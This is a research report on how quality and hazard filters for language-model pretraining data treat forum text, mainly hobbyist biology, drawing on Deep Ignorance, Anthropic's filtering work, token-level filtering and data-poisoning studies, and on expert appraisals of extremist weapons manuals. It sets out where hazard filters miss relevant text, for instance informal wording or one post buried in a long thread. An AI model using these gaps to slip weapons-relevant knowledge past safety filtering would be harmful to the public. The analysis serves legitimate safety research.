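To build FineWeb-Edu, its developers had the language model Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt told it to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favor highly technical pages. They then trained a small model to predict these scores, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored 3 or more. A lesson on how yeast makes bread rise is probably more likely to reach that score than a forum thread about a failed batch of beer, even if someone in the thread gives a better explanation.

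The developers also found that a model trained on FineWeb predicted Reddit and 4chan posts better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, which was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers. This suggests that FineWeb's rule-based filters let through a good deal of forum-like writing and that FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier removes much of it.

Li and colleagues trained DCLM's classifier to recognise good text partly from forum posts. The classifier uses fastText, a simple and very fast method that here relies on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its training data was about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4, and from highly rated posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people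 ask for simple explanations of complicated things.

With these examples, and keeping the top 10 percent of pages, a model scored 41.0 on the same kind of test, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia was the example of good text and 37.5 with a mix like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3. Reddit had influenced filtering before. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points, so Reddit users' votes decided which pages went into the training data. DCLM instead favours pages written in the style of the posts themselves.

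### Survival rates by page format

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how the two quality classifiers affect different kinds of page. They sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats and, separately, 24 topics. To do this, they had a very large language model label a sample, then trained a small model on those labels and ran it on the whole corpus. They then selected the 30 billion tokens that each quality classifier scored highest and recorded how the mix of formats changed.

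The "comment section" format includes discussion forums such as Reddit as well as comments beneath news articles and blogs. These were meant to be separate categories but were merged because language models could not reliably tell them apart. Sites with an explicit question-and-answer format, such as Stack Exchange and Quora, have their own category.

Wettig and colleagues report each format's share of the corpus before and after filtering, but not its survival rate. The rate follows from the sizes of the two corpora:

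survival rate = (share after × 30 billion) ÷ (share before × 200 billion)

Comment sections made up 8.3 percent of the 200 billion tokens, or 16.6 billion. After filtering with FineWeb-Edu, they made up 4.4 percent of the remaining 30 billion tokens, or 1.3 billion, so about 8 percent of the comment-section text survived. After filtering with DCLM, they made up 12.4 percent, or 3.7 billion tokens, so about 22 percent survived. The last two columns of the table apply the same calculation to other formats. Wettig and colleagues did not publish these figures, which are derived.

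| Page format | Share before | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM | Survival, FineWeb-Edu | Survival, DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 22% | 49% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 28% | 21% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 54% | 27% |
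| All text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 15% |

The FineWeb-Edu classifier is almost seven times as likely to keep academic writing as a comment section. The difference is much smaller under DCLM, which keeps 27 percent of academic writing and 22 percent of comment sections. Both classifiers keep question-and-answer forums at above-average rates, and DCLM keeps about half of their text. How much forum text a model is trained on therefore depends heavily on which classifier its developers chose.

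The higher DCLM rates suggest that a forum-like style helps a page pass. The classifier also raised the share of frequently-asked-questions pages to 2.4 times its previous level, as expected from its training examples. But it raised the share of fiction and poetry to 2.9 times, which neither the chatbot conversations nor the Reddit explanations obviously account for. Wettig and colleagues did not test which features of a page caused a high score, so style is a likely but unproven explanation.

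Developers can also choose the mix of formats directly. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on two common benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense. The predicted mix had 5.7 times the usual share of tutorials and 3.5 times that of question-and-answer forums, but only 0.7 times that of comment sections. By the same arithmetic, the mix would keep about 85 percent of the tutorials in the corpus. A DIY biologist's illustrated protocol would probably count as a tutorial, since the category includes DIY instructions. Combining this method with FineWeb-Edu raised a model's average score from 54.2 to 56.2 percent, so developers have a practical reason to keep more how-to text than either classifier alone would keep.

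### Why format and topic rates cannot be multiplied

In the same data, the share of tokens in science and technology, the category that contains biology, rose from 4.1 to 15.8 percent under FineWeb-Edu, a factor of 3.8, and doubled under DCLM. Multiplying the factor for science by the factor for forums may not give a reliable estimate of how much science forum text survives.

This fails for academic science, for example. FineWeb-Edu increased the share of academic writing by a factor of 3.6 and the share of science by a factor of 3.8. Multiplying the product of these factors, 13.7, by the average survival rate of 15 percent gives a survival rate of 205 percent, which would require the filter to keep about twice as much academic science as the corpus contains.

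The error comes from counting one advantage twice. Science pages and academic pages overlap, so each group scores well partly because it contains many pages from the other. Wettig and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they multiplied topic and format shares to design their own mixes. Some combinations required more text than existed, so they used all that was available and increased the other combinations to compensate.

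Estimates below 100 percent are no more reliable. The same calculation gives about 31 percent for science comment sections under FineWeb-Edu and 96 percent for science question-and-answer forums under DCLM, which are possible values but not measurements. To measure the real rates, a researcher would have to count the pages with both labels before and after filtering. Wettig and colleagues have released their labelled corpus, so someone could do this for science forums in general, but its single category for science and technology is far too broad to isolate hobbyist biology.

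Averages by topic and format also explain only part of what the classifiers do. For each classifier, Wettig and colleagues trained a model on data with the same mix of topics and formats that the classifier produces, but picked pages at random within each combination of topic and format. This reproduced 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average benefit but only 35 percent of DCLM's. Much of DCLM's effect therefore comes from choosing between pages of the same kind, so two science threads could easily have different chances of survival.

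### Limits of the survival rates

These rates cover text on all subjects, of which forum text about biology is a tiny part, so they are not survival rates for biothreat-relevant text. In the audit by Mendu and colleagues, how-to pages on illegal activities seemed to pass FineWeb's rules at about the average rate. This evidence is more relevant, but the audit did not separate forums from other sites.

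The rates also leave out earlier losses, because Wettig and colleagues first measured the text after rules and deduplication had cut it from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion. The final 30 billion tokens were only 1.8 percent of the original text. Nobody knows what share of the original came from forums, so we can't tell whether forums had already lost more text than other pages. The yeast example suggests that threads with many short lines may have lost more.

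How much forum text survives also depends on the cut-off. Wettig and colleagues kept the best 15 percent of the text because they needed 30 billion tokens. The released FineWeb-Edu corpus is about 9 percent the size of FineWeb, and DCLM keeps the top 10 percent of pages. If the classifiers favored or penalized forums to the same degree at those cut-offs, about 5 percent of comment-section text would survive FineWeb-Edu and 15 percent would survive DCLM.

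Labelling errors affect the smaller categories most. Where the large model was confident of a page's format, the small model agreed with it 92 percent of the time on average, and about 80 percent of the time in the worst category. If the small model mislabelled 2 percent of comment-section text as question-and-answer forums, that text would make up about a fifth of the question-and-answer category. Rounding the published shares to one decimal place could also, by itself, shift the 49 percent figure by several points.

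Each survival rate is an average over a huge number of websites. The 200-billion-token corpus included 14.7 million site names with no more than a thousand pages each. A community laboratory's wiki would be one of these, and its survival rate could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

### Whether the filters detect false text

A punctuation rule can't detect a wrong temperature, but a classifier trained to recognise good explanations might, if errors tended to come with bad writing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Some opponents of AI companies run websites that feed junk to crawlers. One of these services, Poison Fountain, generates text and code that read normally but contain deliberate mistakes. The researchers collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026, and three annotators checked a sample of 322. They found at least one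 error, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 68 percent of these.

The researchers then ran the collected material through their own reproductions of several filtering pipelines. StarCoder2's filters, which developers use to prepare code for training, kept 93.6 percent of the collected code, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters barely changed the share of defective samples among those the annotators had checked, which was 66.5 percent before filtering and 65.2 percent afterwards.

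The results for ordinary prose are harder to interpret because only 28 percent of the pages from the raw crawl were in English, and both pipelines discard the rest. FineWeb's steps kept 13.0 percent of Poison Fountain's junk text and 8.7 percent of the raw pages, while C4's kept 50.8 percent and 15.3 percent. If all the surviving raw pages were English, about 31 percent of English pages passed FineWeb's steps and 54 percent passed C4's. On that basis, the junk survived less often than normal text under FineWeb and about as often under C4.

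FineWeb's lower rate arose because much of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, not because the text contains errors. Most of the pages that failed broke a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. Genuine technical documentation had an even lower survival rate, 0.3 percent. The reproduced DCLM pipeline rejected almost everything, including nearly 99 percent of pages taken from FineWeb, so its overall rates are not informative. Its classifier alone passed 42.6 percent of the junk text but only 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl.

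Zhang and colleagues also looked for junk pages in a released corpus, FineWeb. The pages came from a different tool, Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of random but grammatical-looking text. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages of one such maze in 2025. Two of its crawls held 36 of those pages, and the researchers found one of the 36 in FineWeb's versions of those crawls. That 2.8 percent survival rate is close to the 3.0 percent that their reproduced pipeline predicted for archived pages from the maze. FineWeb's language classifier had scored the surviving page as English with 98.5 percent confidence, although its text made no sense.

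This evidence is unusually direct, since most research on filters compares averages rather than following known pages. The material was machine-generated, though, and its errors were deliberate. A hobbyist's honest mistake, surrounded by correct statements in ordinary human prose, should be at least as hard for such filters to catch. A researcher could use the same method to measure the survival rate of DIY biology text without handling anything dangerous, by listing harmless pages that Common Crawl had captured and looking them up in FineWeb.

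One project has tried to label accuracy directly. Hojel and colleagues labeled every page in Essential-Web in 12 categories, including subject, format, reasoning depth and "technical correctness". They used the correctness label and others to assemble training sets for mathematics, programming and medicine. To check the labels, they compared the model that generated their training examples with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average across the categories was 0.74. Technical correctness scored 0.52 on random pages and 0.51 on science and engineering pages, the lowest of the 12 categories both times.

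Models that agree with one another may all be making the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues compared models with a better standard, three annotators who agreed with one another almost perfectly (0.92 on a similar scale). When six language models were asked to find the same errors, their agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Newer models may well do better, but running one on billions of pages is expensive, so Hojel and colleagues used a much smaller model to label the full corpus. A further difficulty with practical biology is that the text alone may not show whether a procedure works.

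### Recovering pages that earlier filters rejected

A page that misses a classifier's cut-off may still be used later. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) looked for useful text among pages that Amazon would normally leave out or use sparingly. Their private web corpus was divided into 200 levels of quality. Training mixes usually draw on the top level, so the researchers searched levels 191 to 199 and levels 150 to 190.

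Researchers used Essential-Web's labels and added two more. "Timeliness" separates news and share prices from material that stays useful, such as scientific laws and how-to guides. "Cultural specificity" separates local from universal content. They trained models on pages with each label value to see which values helped, then tested 12 combinations. The best combination kept pages that assumed some education, involved at least moderate reasoning and had lasting value. Only 10.3 percent of the text in levels 191 to 199 met all three conditions.

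That tenth was better training material than the unfiltered top level for mathematics and programming. Varshney and colleagues measured how poorly each model predicted the correct answers to test questions, so lower scores are better. The model trained on that tenth scored 10.9 percent lower than one trained on the top level on a mathematics test, and 13.7 percent lower on two programming tests. Even the text recovered from levels 150 to 190 beat the top level on programming, by 11 to 12 percent, but not on mathematics.

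This kind of recovery is likely to benefit forum text. Question-and-answer forums and tutorials made up a steadily larger share of pages as timeliness scores rose, because a question about why yeast has died is just as useful ten years later. The survival rates above are for a single pass through a single classifier, and a developer who goes back for how-to material could recover some of what that pass left out. Correctness had little to do with which pages came back. Pages labelled "highly correct" helped in the first round of tests, especially for programming, but Varshney and colleagues found stronger signals elsewhere and left the label out of all 12 combinations.

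## What hazard filters do with forum text

A hazard filter for weapons-relevant text may still remove a thread that passes the quality filters. The most detailed public test of such a filter for biology is the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with and without the text their filter flagged. They also examined the removed text, which included Stack Exchange posts.

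### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from DCLM and probably included plenty of forum text, because DCLM's quality classifier was trained partly on Reddit posts. The last 50 billion formed an "annealing" stage, in which developers finish training on richer material. Half of this stage was more DCLM text, and the rest included scientific papers (23 percent of the stage), Wikipedia (7 percent) and about 2.5 million Stack Exchange documents (3 percent). The models differed only in their data, so O'Brien and colleagues can attribute differences in their scores to the filter.

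The filter first checks documents for scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted these terms from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as containing proxy knowledge, and further checks narrowed the list to 6,178. Documents with two or more of the terms go to a classifier, which scores them between 0 and 1, and the filter removes those above a cut-off.

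The "strong" filter removes everything the list flags, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens but uses the classifier in the annealing stage. The table shows the effect on four general tests and on WMDP-Bio, the proxy test, where guessing scores 25 percent.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
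| Annealing documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP-Bio, choosing among four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, rating each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general scores barely fell. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on biothreat-related papers. Running the full filter would have added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training.

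O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained with a much looser filter, which used the classifier throughout with a cut-off of 0.5. This filter removed 0.94 percent of pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million, compared with about 34.5 million for the strong filter. The classifier cleared almost nine in ten of the documents that the list had flagged. The main tests did not include this model, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if a developer removed so little.

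### What the filters removed from Stack Exchange

O'Brien and colleagues counted the removed annealing documents by source and read several randomly chosen ones from each. The vast majority were scientific papers or web pages from DCLM. The strong and weak filters mostly agreed on these but disagreed strongly on Stack Exchange, because the term list flagged many posts that the classifier then cleared.

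Even the posts that the classifier did not clear were often harmless. Most of the removed Stack Exchange documents that O'Brien and colleagues read looked like false positives. Their paper prints two that the weak filter removed. In one, a user asks what "doublet" means in a method for sequencing RNA from single cells, which is ordinary research biology. In the other, which contains no biology, a programmer asks for tools to disguise the code of a .NET desktop program so that people can't work out how it works.

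The weak filter's very low cut-off of 0.0105 helps to explain such mistakes. A post scoring 0.02 would fail, even though that score is far closer to "harmless" than to "relevant". O'Brien and colleagues say they deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. Similar mistakes affected text from other sources, including a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

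A few documents per source are not enough to estimate an error rate, and Stack Exchange is tidier than most forums. Still, the single-cell question is close to what a DIY biologist might ask. If the filter treats hobbyist posts the same way, it will remove a good deal of legitimate advice along with anything dangerous.

### Where the classifier's labels came from

The classifier had little chance to learn what relevant forum text looks like. Its training examples came from three sources:

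| Source of training examples | Relevant | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled collections, almost all scientific papers | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten versions of labelled documents | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |

Papers and their rewrites supplied 90 percent of the relevant examples. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that the examples lacked variety and had a smaller Llama model turn each relevant paper into a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. This added variety, but a rewritten paper keeps the original's facts and probably much of its vocabulary. None of the three formats resembles a forum thread in which several people disagree about why something went wrong.

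The web pages came from DCLM, so some may have been forum threads, but O'Brien and colleagues do not report how many. They chose the pages from those the term list had already flagged, so the classifier received no relevant pages that the list had missed.

### Relevant forum text that a filter misses

A filter can also make the opposite error and keep a relevant thread. This may be more likely with informal text than with papers, because a list of terms taken from scientific papers fits the way scientists write, while hobbyists often describe the same things in everyday words. The classifier only checks documents that the list flags, so improving the classifier would not catch the threads that the list misses.

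O'Brien and colleagues report that the list had a recall of 98 percent on their test sets, but this result cannot be extended to forums. One test set contained only papers and other labelled documents, with their rewrites, and the list caught 98.02 percent of the relevant ones. The other set added 1,027 relevant web pages, and recall rose to 98.21 percent. The list had to catch all the added pages because the researchers had used it to select them, and 98.21 percent is exactly the recall one would expect if it did. The test therefore does not measure how many relevant web pages the list misses.

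O'Brien and colleagues also argue that the filters' recall must be high because the filtered models scored so poorly on WMDP-Bio. Many of the benchmark's questions came from papers, so the low scores are reasonable evidence about how well the filters caught papers, but not forum text. The researchers did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been a large task. Nobody therefore knows what share of relevant forum text the filters caught.

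### A classifier that learned from forums

In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) took their labels from forums instead. To build a training set for a cybersecurity assistant, they trained a classifier on Reddit and Stack Exchange posts and arXiv preprints. They wanted to collect security text, whereas a hazard filter would remove it, but the classification problem is much the same.

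The labels took almost no effort, because they came from forum categories, tags and keywords already attached to the texts. Suryanto and colleagues started with 9.27 million training examples and kept 4.62 million after dropping very short texts, which are hard to classify without context. They then tested the classifier on web articles, a format that was not among its training sources. It found 90.2 percent of the security articles, and 93.8 percent of the articles it flagged were about security. When they applied it to FineWeb, it selected 125 million documents, about half a percent of the total.

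These results suggest that a classifier can learn a subject from forums and recognise it in articles. O'Brien and colleagues needed roughly the reverse, a classifier that could learn a subject from articles and recognise it in forums, but they could not test this with their labels. The length rule also cut the test set from 459,000 texts to about 2,460 and must have removed many one-line replies from the training data. RedSage's classifier may therefore do badly on the short posts that distinguish forums from articles.

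Copying the method for biology would be harder. A forum's categories show which posts are about biology, but no ordinary forum has a category for biology that could help someone build a weapon, so experts would have to label those few posts themselves. The categories could still supply millions of harmless posts, which might train a classifier not to flag topics like single-cell sequencing and .NET.

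### Anthropic's filtering experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless examples, and a version without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones.

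Chen and colleagues compared six detection methods, most of them on these synthetic documents. The best method, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written policy and asking it to flag violations, had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the small model for the main filtering and tried adding Sonnet as a second check on what the small model flagged.

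The filter was useless in the second check, where models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differed too much from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet had done well. Forum threads, with their slang, jokes and half-finished replies, probably resemble a chatbot's answers even less than the average web page does.

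With the small model alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. By the same measure, the strong filter in Deep Ignorance removed 42 percent on the multiple-choice version of its test, although the models and questions were different. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged text and found the kind of information they wanted to remove. This checks the classifier's precision, but they do not report how much harmful text it missed or how it handled forums.

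Anthropic has since become more doubtful about filtering. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards there, wrote on X that removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and he thought an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists. He gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how far this contradicts the 2025 results. Those results were based on small drops on a multiple-choice test, and a developer would reasonably want more evidence before relying on filtering.

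Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes filtering as "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The post presents an alternative, developed with AE Studio, that gives a model a removable group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text updates only the virology group, which the developer can later delete. In tests with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used the method in its Claude models. Like filtering, the method requires a way to recognise virology text, so it would face the same difficulty with forum posts.

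Other developers disclose even less about their filters. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. It also quotes Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, who calls AI companies "incredibly secretive" about such work.

### One relevant post in a long thread

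Most of these filters judge a whole document, which suits a paper on a single subject better than a thread that changes subject. In a harmless example, a developer wants to remove text about growing yeast. A thread about kitchen equipment has 50 posts of 100 words each. One post explains how to keep a yeast culture alive and contains five words typical of text about growing yeast.

Those words make up 5 percent of the post but only 0.1 percent of the thread, so a filter that scores density would rate the thread as almost free of yeast. One of the methods Chen and colleagues tried scores density by dividing the number of names from a sensitive list by the length of the document. A neural classifier does not calculate a simple average, but one trained on papers has learned from documents that stay on the subject throughout, unlike this thread.

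O'Brien and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting long documents into chunks and removing a document if any chunk scores above the cut-off. But their classifier can process up to 8,192 tokens at once, and the whole kitchen thread is about 6,700 tokens, so the yeast post would still be scored in the same chunk as the other 49 posts.

A rule that counts listed terms would catch the yeast post in a thread of any length, but long threads also collect accidental matches. If every post has a 2 percent chance of containing one listed term by accident, a thread of five posts has a 0.4 percent chance of reaching two matches, and a thread of 50 posts has a 26 percent chance. A term list may therefore be unusually likely to flag long threads wrongly, while a document-level score may be unusually likely to miss relevant text in them.

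Removing the kitchen thread loses 49 posts that had nothing to do with yeast, and keeping it leaves the one post about yeast in the training data.

### Filtering parts of a document

A filter that works on individual tokens could avoid this choice. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because models of this size are too weak to show dangerous knowledge itself.

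Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to decide whether it belongs to medical content. Context matters because, as they point out, "virus" may refer to an infection or to computer security. They tried two ways of filtering. In one, the model can see the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces those tokens, so the model never sees them. In the kitchen thread, this could remove most of the yeast post and leave the conversation around it.

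Filtering individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents. At the largest model size, token filtering left the model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document removal, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also did less damage to the model's ability in biology. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

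The experiment did not test forums specifically. About three-quarters of the classifier's training documents were academic papers, and the rest came from FineWeb-Edu, whose educational filter keeps only about 8 percent of comment-section text. The models were also trained on FineWeb-Edu, so their training data contained few threads with one relevant post among many. The classifier's F1 score was 0.89 on FineWeb-Edu pages, and Rathi and Radford do not report a separate score for forum posts.

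Labelling single words is laborious, so they trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents and found them only slightly worse than classifiers trained on word labels. Researchers could therefore have a language model label whole forum threads and still get a classifier that picks out individual posts.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, though, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter cut-off compensated for poor labels in large enough models, but those models also lost some harmless knowledge. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. If so, threads the filter misses would matter more as models improve.

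*DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses a subject, has similar gaps. It also uses medicine as a stand-in, in models of up to about a billion parameters, and its experiments did not vary the classifier's quality or examine medical subfields that the classifier missed. The classifier used for filtering also sorted some of the test data, so any kind of medical text it failed to recognise could pass through the filter and also be missing from the test, which would make the filter look better than it was.

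### Training on corrupted biology documents

Forum text that filters miss would be less worrying if its mistakes made a model worse at biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related idea, hoping that teaching a model false beliefs would make true ones harder to restore. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the 24,453 papers in WMDP's collection of proxy documents. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the technical content with thoroughly muddled school-level cell biology. They added these documents to the annealing stage of training for models whose data had already gone through the strong filter.

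The corrupted documents didn't work as a safeguard. They seemed to slightly slow the models' later learning of the real material, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests they added no protection, and the models' WMDP-Bio scores often rose.

If the rewriting was thorough, the false papers cannot have taught the models true facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biological-sounding text made the models better at guessing answers from their wording. They also suggest that the errors, made separately in each document, did not teach the models any consistent false account. Training on incompatible accounts of the same procedure is unlikely to make a model favour one of them.

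Mistakes on forums are probably just as inconsistent, because different people get different things wrong. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that bad advice protects a model, and developers should not leave threads in a corpus in the hope that it will. But the experiment is only weak evidence that false text adds real knowledge, since the higher scores may reflect better guessing.

The rewritten papers also differ from forum threads in that they were meant to be wrong throughout, while a thread often contains a mistake and its correction a few lines apart. The filter had also removed most of the accurate papers beforehand, whereas an ordinary corpus includes textbooks and articles that get right what a thread gets wrong. O'Brien and colleagues did not test which version a model would learn from such a mix.

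### Removing only forums or only manuals

None of these experiments removed only forum text or only extremist manuals. Deep Ignorance removed papers, news, encyclopedia articles and forum posts together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. The separate contributions of forums and manuals to a model's knowledge of biology are unknown.

A forum-only test would be feasible because O'Brien and colleagues have released copies of their models from the end of the first 500 billion training tokens. A researcher could repeat only the annealing stage, which is 9 percent of the training, once with Stack Exchange's biology posts and once without them. A third run that instead removed an equal amount of other biology text would show whether forums matter more than their size suggests. Measuring the effect would be harder, since WMDP-Bio is a poor test of practical troubleshooting. The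 researcher would need new questions about harmless laboratory work whose answers people learn mainly from experience.

The same approach would probably fail for manuals because there are so few of them. On the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that O'Brien and colleagues consider hard to guess, sampling error alone is about 1.6 percentage points. The effect of removing a hundred documents from a corpus of 410 million would be hard to distinguish from that error unless it changed the model's knowledge a great deal.

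Data attribution may be more sensitive. It estimates how much each piece of training text raised or lowered a model's performance. *Bergson* (2026) describes a software library for this and applies it to a strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model that had been further trained on 130 million tokens, 85 percent of them from WMDP's proxy documents. Removing the tokens that the method rated as most useful increased the model's error on WMDP-Bio 21 times as much as removing random ones. Applied to harmless hobbyist posts, the same method could estimate which parts of a thread a model learns from, such as whether it learns more from a mistaken reply or from the correction.

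## Expert appraisals of extremist manuals

A few specialists have read extremist manuals and checked them against published science to try to determine whether the instructions would work. Filters and corpus audits cannot show this. The specialists' public assessments are mostly unfavorable, though less so for chemical poisons and toxins than for living pathogens.

### How specialists appraise a manual

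Appraisers first need the texts. FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reports that its researchers drew on the enormous amount of material that jihadists (supporters of al-Qaeda and similar groups) publish about their own movement. Translators then translate the instructions for the team's chemists and microbiologists, who compare each procedure with the scientific literature. They apply the first three tests of an operationally meaningful text by asking whether the procedure is correct, whether steps are missing, and whether the intended reader could carry it out. The fourth test is whether the text adds anything to what is easy to find, and applying it requires tracing where the writer got the material.

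Few organisations can fully appraise extremist manuals, because a team needs linguists, scientists who know the substances, and permission to hold texts that may be a crime to possess. In practice, these organisations are defence laboratories, police and intelligence services, and a handful of academic centres that study weapons proliferation.

Expert reviewers also have good reason to keep their results short or secret. A full appraisal of a weapons manual would give anyone trying to follow it a better guide than the manual itself, and naming the sound recipes would amount to recommending them. In the home-brewing thread about inactive yeast, for example, a reviewer could say that one of the three replies was wrong without giving much away, but identifying that reply and explaining the mistake would improve on the thread's advice.

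In a threat assessment, the Council of the EU (2025) notes that terrorists may draw on manuals circulating on social media, but the published version replaces the text that follows with the word "DELETED". A 2026 Council document bases its threat picture partly on confidential assessments.

### Salama and Hansell's verdicts on al-Qaeda's literature

*Does Intent Equal Capability?* (Salama and Hansell, November 2005) is one of the most detailed public appraisals of extremist manuals. It covers books, manuals and web pages by al-Qaeda and its supporters. Analysts at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, translated the production instructions from Arabic and assessed their merit and accuracy. The instructions covered three chemical agents, two toxins, one living pathogen (the plague bacterium) and some lesser poisons. The sample also included several postings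 on nuclear and radiological weapons.

Production instructions made up very little of this literature. Most of it was religious doctrine, ideology, news and advice to supporters. Only a small part dealt with operations, and only a minority of that part with unconventional weapons. Most pages on those weapons covered their history, legitimacy and effects. Salama and Hansell note that one website's post on everyday camera use was longer and more thorough than the instructions for making a toxin into a weapon.

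| Weapon type | What the analysts assessed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical poisons | Instructions for three agents | Crude and small-scale at best; insufficient to make one of the three |
| Toxins | Instructions for two toxins | Amateurish; enough for a small, crude amount of one, unlikely to succeed for the other |
| Living pathogens | Instructions for one bacterium | Rudimentary |
| Radiological weapons | A general article | No detailed directions |
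| Nuclear weapons | Several postings | One "ludicrous"; the most serious one still had basic technical flaws |

Salama and Hansell concluded that the chemical and biological instructions were good only for making small quantities of crude agent, unsuitable for killing large numbers of people. The literature also contained very little on the later stages of turning a substance into a weapon. Yet the two authors described most of the instructions as specific and easy to follow. Clear instructions can still describe a poor procedure, and a quality filter might well keep them.

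These verdicts judge the manuals as guides to mass-casualty terrorism. A text called "amateurish" by that standard can still be useful to an attacker with a smaller aim. The instructions for one toxin did fairly well on the first three tests by this lower standard, and Salama and Hansell thought the product more suitable for poisoning or assassination than for mass-casualty attacks.

Some experts cite Libya to show how hard chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are to make. Libya had 120 chemical, 800 nuclear and 4,000 missile specialists and spent hundreds of millions of dollars. When it disarmed in 2003, it had 23 tons of mustard gas and virtually no capacity to produce nuclear or biological weapons. This is a strong reason to doubt that a few people with a manual could build an arsenal. It is much weaker evidence about a lone poisoner, who needs far less than Libya wanted.

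Salama and Hansell could not tell whether the movement was secretly circulating better instructions than the ones it published. All the appraisals came from analysts at one centre, and the texts are now more than twenty years old.

### The Norwegian appraisal

Anne Stenersen, a researcher at FFI, trained in social science and Arabic, so she needed colleagues from the natural sciences to judge recipes. In 2007 she published an article on jihadist chemical and biological manuals in *Jane's Intelligence Review*, a defence magazine. Jihadica's *New Study of Jihadi WMD Chatter*, a blog post by an FFI colleague, describes a larger appraisal in which Stenersen and the institute's scientists assessed the quality and effectiveness of the many recipes and manuals on jihadist forums. The colleague called it the most fascinating of FFI's studies on the subject and regretted that it was exempt from public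 disclosure.

An appraisal that combined expertise in Arabic and laboratory work would be very useful evidence. The absence of a public one is only weak evidence of what it would find, because secrecy would make sense whatever it concluded.

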